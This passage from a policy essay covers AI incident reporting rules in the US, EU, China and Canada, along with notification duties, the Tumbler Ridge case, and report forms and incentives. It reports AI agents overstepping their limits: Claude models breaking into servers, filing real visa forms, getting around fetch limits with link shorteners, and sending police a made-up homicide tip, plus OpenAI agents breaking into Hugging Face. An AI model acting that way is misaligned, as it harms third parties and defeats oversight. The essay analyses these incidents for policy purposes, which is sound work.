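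The states also differ from the EU on follow-up reports. A developer that learns more after its first report to California may amend it, whereas signatories of the EU Code must send updates and a final report that includes the root cause. If a developer files a vague report in California on the fifteenth day and never amends it, the reporting provisions of SB 53 set no deadline for telling the state the cause.

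New York opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. Both laws also require the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

### Rules that were not written for AI

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Older laws cover some of the consequences.

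A publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Importance is measured in money, so a flaw that exposes 200 people's conversations about suicide could be immaterial to a company worth a trillion dollars.

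Suppose an AI company discovers that it has exposed the private chats of 20,000 people, some of them in Europe. It has 72 hours to tell a European data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If NIS2 covers the company and the incident is significant, it must also send an early warning within 24 hours. It may have to report to the AI Office within 15 days. In the United States, the company has to work out which states its users live in and what each state's law requires.

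China's deadlines are much shorter. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, described draft rules from December 2023 that would have given companies one hour to report cybersecurity incidents in the three most serious of four levels. Losses above 5 million yuan, about $694,000 at the time, would have been enough to trigger this deadline. The final measures kept the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure and gave most other network operators four hours. They cover failures of networks and data, so they would apply to an AI system that caused such a failure, but not to one that only recommended the wrong dose of a medicine for a child. China's separate rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content but don't specify a number of hours.

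An hour is enough time to report a failure, but rarely enough to find out whether an AI model caused it. Very short deadlines make sense when an authority can limit the damage the same day, as with a power cut or a spreading attack.

### The federal process in the United States

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents, as Hoefer recounts. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which includes channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

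On 3 November, Hoefer wrote that the government was still building this system. No statute backs the White House's call to report "immediately" by setting a deadline and naming a recipient for AI developers in general. A company that wants to comply can brief the White House, as Anthropic did, or contact the agencies.

Congress could pass the missing law. Merken and Scarcella describe one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover events that California's law mostly leaves out, because companies would have to report them even if nobody had been hurt. A Senate proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking precautions, but that evidence would be about safeguards rather than incidents.

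California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, but breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that choose it, although the October guidance covers control incidents and may not match California's definition closely enough to qualify.

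### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four groups of actions its models had taken without authorisation during tests and in the company's own work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations, briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites, and notified each agency.

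In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page had no description of the killer.

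The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's call as 7 October, two days before the company published its account. Hoefer adds that Anthropic had detected the tip in late September, and suggests treating the delays as separate clocks. Taking "late September" to mean 21 to 30 September, they come to:

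| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | 18 July to late September | 65 to 74 days |
| Time to report to the police | Late September to 7 October | 7 to 16 days |
| Time to publish | 7 to 9 October | 2 days |

The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) said the authorities had criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. But Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, starting at detection, would have cut the 81 days between the tip and the call by at most 13 days. Taking one or two weeks to call after detection is still slow for a matter this simple, because the company had the text and the name of the website, and a detective could have been following a false lead.

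None of the laws in the table at the start of this section clearly required the call, since nobody was hurt and no one had broken into a computer. The tip may not have been a control incident either, because the model had permission to carry out tasks on web pages and no one had told it not to submit forms. Anthropic's visa application case fits that term better, because the model had been told to use a practice form but filed real ones.

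EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one of the 20 visa applications dates from May and the other 19 from August. If Anthropic had caught and fixed the fault in May, it might have prevented the August applications.

Anthropic took longer still to find a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. When Anthropic searched its test transcripts for its July disclosure, it found three break-ins but missed the set of transcripts that included this one. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the break-in public on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

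The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The false tip was seven weeks old when Anthropic published this result. Either the search didn't include that test, or Claude missed the tip or ranked it as less serious. A reporting deadline would not have helped, because Anthropic did not yet know that it had anything to report.

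Sometimes an outsider detects the incident first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on 23 October. The rules in California, New York and the EU require the developer to report, even when a tester has the logs and notices the problem. A tester's contract should therefore set a deadline for notifying the developer, much as the EU's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours.

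### What goes into a report

The European Commission's form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is still a draft. Sidhu and colleagues have proposed an alternative for AI incidents in general. The last column of this table shows what the pharmacy's developer might enter in a first report.

| Subject | Commission's draft | Sidhu and colleagues' form | Pharmacy case |
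| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | Initial, follow-up, final or combined, with the date of the next report | Initial, follow-up or final, with an ID that links them | Initial |
| Sender | Provider, deployer, authorised representative or other | Developer, deployer, user, third party or other | Developer |
| Dates | Incident, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Started 3 November, detected 5 November, end unknown |
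| System | EU database number, serial number, batch number, software and firmware versions | Model name and version, intended and actual use, tools, safeguards | Snapshot of 18 September, with web search |
| Events | One box for the fault, its effects and the likely cause | What the system visibly did, without causes | Gave the dose for the wrong strength of syrup |
| Harm | Eight boxes that follow the Act's definition | Seven everyday types, such as physical, psychological and financial harm, plus "other" | Harm to health; physical harm |
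| People affected | Estimated number of users | Users and non-users separately | 41 users, at least one non-user |
| Cause | Preliminary findings, then a root cause in the final report | Suspected factors to tick from the start, including user behaviour | System issue |

The Commission's form seems to be adapted from one for physical products. One field refers to the "manufacturer", and others cover firmware versions and batch numbers, which a chatbot doesn't have. In the pharmacy's case, the most important details were the search query that dropped a word and the page it returned. On the Commission's form, these would have to go into the general description, where an official comparing 500 reports could easily miss them. Sidhu and colleagues' form has a better place for them, a field for how the system was set up and which tools it could use. In a first report, neither form has a dedicated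 field for the version of the standing instructions, whether the weights have changed since the incident, or whether the developer has saved a copy.

The girl is also hard to record on the Commission's form, because it has a space for the number of users affected and her mother was the user. A developer could enter 41 there without counting the child in hospital, who had not used the chatbot. Counting non-users separately solves this. It would also help with cases like Grok's, in which most of the people insulted had never used the chatbot.

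Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's form doesn't define when an incident ends. It could be the day the developer repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. In the pharmacy's case these could be weeks apart, because the chatbot stopped giving doses on the first day but the search tool stayed broken. Sidhu and colleagues' own form uses the date the system returned to normal, which makes reports comparable but leaves out how long the girl was ill.

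Providers also need to take care when describing causes. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider need not report harm from wrong and unexpected use of its system, as opposed to foreseeable misuse. A provider that blames the user is therefore also arguing that it did not have to report the harm. Sidhu and colleagues' form lets the sender tick both "user behaviour" and a fault in the model or system, which suits a jailbreak much better than having to choose one.

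The Commission's draft is stronger on what happens after the first report. The provider has to say what it has done about the fault, what it will investigate next, and whether it has reviewed its risk assessment. The provider can also close a case as "non-reportable" if it gives reasons. This is valuable because a company that isn't sure whether an event qualifies can report within the deadline and withdraw the report later. OpenAI was in roughly that position after the Hugging Face break-in.

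Other designs cover much more or much less. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, and senders can record whether an incident affected particular groups, such as children or trade unions. California requires its form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The form need not name the model. A form this short is easy to complete within 24 hours, but an official could not use it to tell whether two companies had reported the same fault.

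Asking for little information at first and more later is a sensible compromise. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this, and the Code of Practice already does it. Sidhu and colleagues present their form as a starting point, so the next step should be to have developers, doctors and ordinary users fill it in for the same incident and compare their answers.

### Reports on a schedule

All these forms describe single events, but companies also send regular reports, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Large frontier developers must send California summaries of internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own policy.

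California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, relies only on scheduled reports. From 1 July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of crisis referrals from the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the reports may not contain personal information. A referral made in January 2026 may not be reported to the state until 18 months later, and then only as part of a total.

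The total number of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each handle 10 million conversations a year, and in 1,000 of them the user is at risk of suicide. The first company's filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, so it makes about 1,900 referrals. The second company's filter catches only half and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it makes about 10,500. The second company misses five times as many people in danger (500 against 100) but reports more than five times as many referrals. Its higher total doesn't show that its users are more troubled or that the company is more careful.

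The figures would be easier to interpret if operators also reported the number of conversations, the filter's error rates on a checked sample, and the date of any change to its threshold. Even then, the death of a user after months of conversations with a companion chatbot might appear in the annual figures only as a few referrals, or not at all.

Scheduled reports work better for events that are too common or minor to report individually. The pharmacy's developer found 40 wrong doses besides the mother's. If no other child had been harmed, filing 40 separate reports would have wasted time. A quarterly report could have given the number of wrong doses per 100,000 questions about medicines in a single line, and a sudden rise in that rate might have led someone to find the broken search tool before the girl fell ill.

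## Telling affected people, the police and the public

The other 40 parents who got the wrong dose need to hear about it within hours, long before the developer's first report to an authority is due. The reporting rules in the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to report to an authority, but not to tell the people they harmed.

### Affected people and organisations

The clearest duty to notify individuals concerns leaked data. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people about a breach of their personal data without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to if encryption made the data unreadable or if it has since removed the risk, and it can make a public announcement instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. A leak of 20,000 people's chats about their illnesses would almost certainly require notice. This duty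 would not apply to the chatbot that gave the wrong dose, because it exposed nobody's data.

For dangerous answers, people have to rely on older law. Courts in many American states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger discovered after a sale. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, says a reasonable seller would give a warning if:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
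- the seller can identify the people at risk and can assume that they don't know about it
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them

The pharmacy's case meets all four conditions if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, which is still in dispute. Under the second condition, a company that keeps no logs may owe the 40 parents nothing, because it can't identify them.

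The developer often can't contact affected people itself, because only the deployer, such as a pharmacy, knows who its customers are. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must correct, disable or recall it and inform deployers. The pharmacy would then have to decide whether to write to its customers.

Organisations can also be victims, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 lists "Coordinate with Affected Parties" as the eighth of its ten practices, followed by notifying the government and informing the public. It also advises companies to set up channels through which affected third parties can contact them.

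*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article in TechRadar, criticised the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism seems fair in at least one respect. A victim can't enforce voluntary guidance, so the company decides when to make contact, as Anthropic did with the Philadelphia police. The agencies also put coordination with affected parties in the last of five stages, after recovery. They may not mean the stages as a strict timetable, but a company with someone else's agent on its servers needs to be told during the response when the intrusion happened, which accounts the agent used and which files it opened.

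### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 11 to 13 at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

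OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Her conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

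British Columbia gives a harsher account in the lawsuit it filed in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province drew on whistleblowers and reporting by the Wall Street Journal, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Both accounts could be true, since some staff could have wanted to call the police while the company decided that the case fell below its threshold.

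After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the attack, as already scheduled, and the province says the company didn't mention the account. According to *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*, OpenAI asked the province a day later for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting. The public learned of the ban about ten days after the attack.

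### Changes in policy and law

O'Leary wrote on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI in Ottawa. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the company's automated systems. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. It had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, method or time.

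OpenAI had begun revising those criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter. If the looser version was already in use before the attack, reviewing old bans under it might have led OpenAI to refer this case to the police in time, but O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Solomon later said OpenAI would recheck previously flagged cases under its new standards, though a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Rechecking old cases seems the most useful of these steps, since anyone the old rules missed may still be dangerous.

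OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the current process. Automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The few that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. For users who may harm themselves, ChatGPT suggests crisis services, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. The company doesn't specifically mention warning the person a user has threatened.

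Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". More than 30 relatives of victims and survivors have sued in California. The province's suit names OpenAI and Altman, and seeks its recovery costs and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province asserts that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but only if the police had found enough in June to keep her from getting or using a gun the following February.

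The Tumbler Ridge case is hard for outsiders to judge because the shooter's conversations remain private. OpenAI has refused to give them to the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is also asking a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

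In June the federal government put forward Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. Section 58(1) would require a chatbot company to submit a safety plan to a new regulator. The plan would include the company's criteria and processes, "if any exist", for telling the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, according to The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that the company would also have to disclose how often it notifies the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the company would not have to search for harmful content and that the government would settle many details later in regulations.

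So a company with no process for calling the police could apparently comply by saying that it has none. British Columbia welcomed Bill C-34 but said it fell short of what the province wanted. The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) that the province's attorney general asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code as well. On 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, and MediaPolicy.ca said in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that it expected changes.

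### Whether to require a warning

The model for a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. This can mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or both. The argument for extending the duty to chatbot companies is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and sometimes only the company has the information that could stop a killing.

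But a therapist has met the patient, while a company may know only that an account holder typed some alarming paragraphs, which might describe a real plan or be fiction. The company also has hundreds of millions of users, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning to kill someone. The company's filters and reviewers identify 90 of them but also wrongly refer one in 100,000 of the other users to the police. The police would get about 5,090 referrals, and only 1.8% of them would be correct.

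That doesn't make the referrals pointless. Let p be the chance that a referral is right, q the chance that a police visit then prevents the killing, B the value of preventing it and C the harm done by a needless visit. Referring someone is worthwhile if

pqB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + qB)

Suppose preventing a killing does as much good as 1,000 needless visits do harm, and a visit to a real plotter prevents the killing one time in five. Referrals then do more good than harm if p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and a 1.8% chance is well above that. If a needless visit is ten times as harmful, perhaps because armed officers sometimes shoot people in a mental crisis, the threshold rises to 4.8% and the same referrals do more harm than good. OpenAI has said it avoids over-enforcement partly because of the distress such visits can cause.

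The effect on people the police never visit is harder to deal with. In this example, the 90 correct referrals would prevent 18 killings. Suppose a million people in distress stopped confiding in the chatbot for fear of the police, and it would have kept one in 50,000 of them from killing themselves or somebody else. The policy would then cause 20 deaths, more than it prevented. Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is some evidence from therapy. In a 2014 study comparing US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that requiring therapists to warn people about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because those patients stopped talking or therapists stopped treating them. This is one study of a very different relationship, so it is a reason for caution but can't predict what would happen with chatbots.

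Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes the privacy argument that a law punishing companies for failing to report users encourages them to monitor everyone more closely. The same reasoning would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, which also pass through technology companies. Geist would instead require companies to publish their criteria for calling the police, along with yearly totals of their disclosures. The Epoch Times article criticizes even Bill C-34's milder rule, because companies may read it as encouragement to pass on private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill may affect.

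Existing law mostly allows companies to give warnings but doesn't require them to. Canadian and American privacy laws let companies disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The 24-hour rules in California and New York cover only critical safety incidents, and a user planning a shooting doesn't count as one. In the EU, however, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime isn't imminent. Companies don't have to search for such crimes. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

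A narrow duty to report threats to the police seems better than either a general duty to monitor or no duty. It would apply only after trained staff had read a conversation and concluded that the user seriously threatened someone's life. Companies could avoid this duty by reviewing fewer conversations, so they would also have to publish how many they reviewed and how many they referred to the police. If executives overruled staff who wanted to call the police, they would have to record their reasons. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a record would have shown whether the province's main allegation was true.

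### What the public gets to see

The public will see very little of what companies report to American states. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and will start sending an annual summary to the governor and legislative leaders in 2028, Bot Mutiny reports. California also exempts individual reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

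| | New York | California | Voluntary company accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the public read the original report? | No | No | The company publishes what it likes |
| First summary | 2028 | By 1 January 2027 | Whenever the company chooses |
| Names the company | No | No | Yes |
| Detail | Combined totals | Combined totals | Sometimes a full account of one event |
| Who chooses the events | The law, through its definition | The law, through its definition | The company |

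Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because so few train models above the states' computing threshold. If California describes a July break-in at another AI company, informed readers will recognise OpenAI. They would learn almost nothing from a vaguer entry such as "one loss of control". The first summary could truthfully list no incidents, even though AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems that year, because Fischer and Presta found no breakout that had clearly met the state's definition.

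Companies' voluntary accounts of incidents have been much more informative. OpenAI published a full report on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after first disclosing it, and xAI published the exact instructions that had made Grok offensive. But in these accounts, as in their reports on misuse, companies can leave out whatever they find most embarrassing and stop publishing at any time.

The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give them. Journalists can still sometimes find out whether a report exists, as Euractiv did with RubyGems, but only if they know what to ask about.

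### What companies have promised

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies' commitments on serious incidents. It found no published framework for reporting such incidents at any of the five American companies.

| Company | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Commitment to tell a government about a dangerous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None found | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than its second level of safeguards |
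| OpenAI | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Aims to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety |
| Meta | None found | None found |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Chinese law requires reports of unlawful content and misuse | No separate company commitment listed |

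The two commitments in the last column concern a model's capabilities, so neither would require a call about a child's overdose. Google DeepMind's is also weaker than it looks, because the company only "aims" to share information, and only if that would make frontier AI safer.

A company marked "None found" may still have been prepared. In self-reported answers to the institute, OpenAI said it had formal response plans, staff on call and the ability to roll a model back quickly everywhere. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year and had an agreed way to reach government agencies within 24 hours.

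The comparison also shows that much depended on law even then. The missing frameworks matter less in Europe for Anthropic and OpenAI because both have signed the Code of Practice. SB 53 has since filled part of the gap in California, but only for critical safety incidents. Outside Europe, a company that doesn't disclose an ordinary injury is probably not breaking a promise or a reporting law written for AI.

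### How much secrecy is justified

Security justifies withholding some details temporarily, as it does with jailbreaks. If a report on an escaped agent describes a flaw in widely used software, that passage can stay secret until other companies have had time to install a patch.

Trade secrets justify withholding less. The developer in the pharmacy case could publish the date, the wrong dose and the word missing from the search query without revealing how it trains its models. Even standing instructions are not always secret, since xAI publishes Grok's. If a report contains sensitive engineering details, the company can black them out and release the rest. Victims' privacy is often a stronger reason for redaction, particularly after a suicide.

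Companies also argue that they will be more candid if their reports stay private, because competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers can't use them. This is plausible, but where the law fines companies for failing to report, secrecy should mainly affect how much detail they give, rather than whether they report.

The main problem with secrecy is that only the company and the authority can check the account. OpenAI's statement that the June conversations fell below its threshold may be correct, but the families can't verify it. Secrecy also makes it harder to get compensation. The RAISE Act does not let injured people sue under the Act itself. It leaves their rights under other laws intact, but they can't use those rights unless they know that something went wrong. British Columbia relied on leaks and newspaper reports for some of its most important allegations.

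Other developers also miss out on timely warnings. If a company reports a faulty search tool to California in early January 2027, its competitors might first read about it a year later, as part of a published total. An authority could warn them privately within days, without naming the company. That would protect other children as well as a public warning would, but it would give the injured girl's parents no information they could check.

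California already lets frontier developers black out passages in their published safety frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state could apply the same rule to incident reports. Medical device makers still file reports with the US Food and Drug Administration, even though the agency puts most of them in a searchable public database after removing patients' names.

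Publishing incident reports 90 days after filing would be a reasonable default. In the pharmacy case, the parents would hear about the overdose on the day the developer learned of it, and other users of the search tool would hear within the week. If the developer filed its first report on the last possible day, 20 November, the public version would appear on 18 February 2027. A company that wanted to hide a passage for longer would have to convince the authority that the passage was still dangerous, and ask again every 90 days.

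## How rules can encourage candid reports

A company that expects the public to read its incident report has a reason to leave things out or to decide that the event wasn't reportable. Fischer and Presta observe that companies still choose how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. Fines are the usual remedy, but those in American state law are small compared with what a candid report can cost a company.

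### When it pays to report

Consider a company that cares only about money. It will report an incident if

c < d × F

where c is the cost of reporting, d is the chance that someone finds out if the company stays silent, and F is the penalty for silence. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $200,000, so reporting pays only if it costs less than that. This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real chance of discovery, and a court can impose less than the maximum.

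New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Chance of discovery | Cost below which reporting pays, $1 million fine | Cost below which reporting pays, $3 million fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 90% | $900,000 | $2.7 million |

Under SB 53, California can fine only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of these takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so. EU fines can be much larger.

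The inequality leaves out reputation, lawsuits and employees who speak up, and any of these can matter more than the fine. Suppose customers would take $50 million of business elsewhere if they learned of a cover-up. The expected cost of silence is then 20% of $51 million, or $10.2 million, and only $200,000 of that comes from the fine. But suppose injured people would also win $20 million in court once they knew what had happened. Reporting would then cost the company $20 million for certain, while silence would cost $14.2 million on average (20% of $71 million), so the company would keep quiet.

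The inequality also applies only if the company knows about the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them. Anthropic found its models' fourth break-in only because staff went back through old test transcripts. A company that never rechecked its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer.

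### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | What the industries show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies to account | Few systems do both |
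| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Eight of the nine industries go beyond independent databases |
| Kind of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most safety systems don't take reports about rights |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm often go into the same system |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandates usually cover only severe harm |
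| The reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies that must report usually have to identify themselves to the authority |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Learning requires someone to investigate and analyse the reports |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. People are less likely to admit mistakes, as a system for learning needs them to, if the recipient can fine them. But a system for accountability needs a recipient with that power. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. Agencies that don't regulate an industry tend to run the systems meant for learning.

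Reporting mandates can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

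Vague definitions also give companies room to withhold information. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same fault. SB 53's category for deceptive models seems open to the same tactics.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

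On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over running it. The scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts read each report, remove anything that identifies the sender, and send them a dated slip that proves they filed a report.

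The slip gives its holder limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within 10 days, the violation was accidental, and the FAA has not found another violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes on reports about those. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace by mistake therefore gains by reporting it.

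The scheme's two million reports average roughly 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, it has revealed hazards that no other source had. The total doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported, though, because reporting is voluntary. For one kind of event, Wei and Heim cite a better estimate, from a study which found that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA, through one main system and at least 10 others. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault, so pilots are probably less forthcoming about their own errors.

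The railways copied this model with much less success. NASA runs a confidential scheme for them too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. One difference is that pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval, whereas railway workers can use the rail scheme only if their employer has joined.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A friendly relationship between developers and their regulator could also give the industry too much influence. These are good reasons not to rely on companies volunteering, but they matter less for a scheme that takes reports from individual engineers, because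 such a scheme could start without any company's agreement.

### Compulsory reporting for drugs and devices

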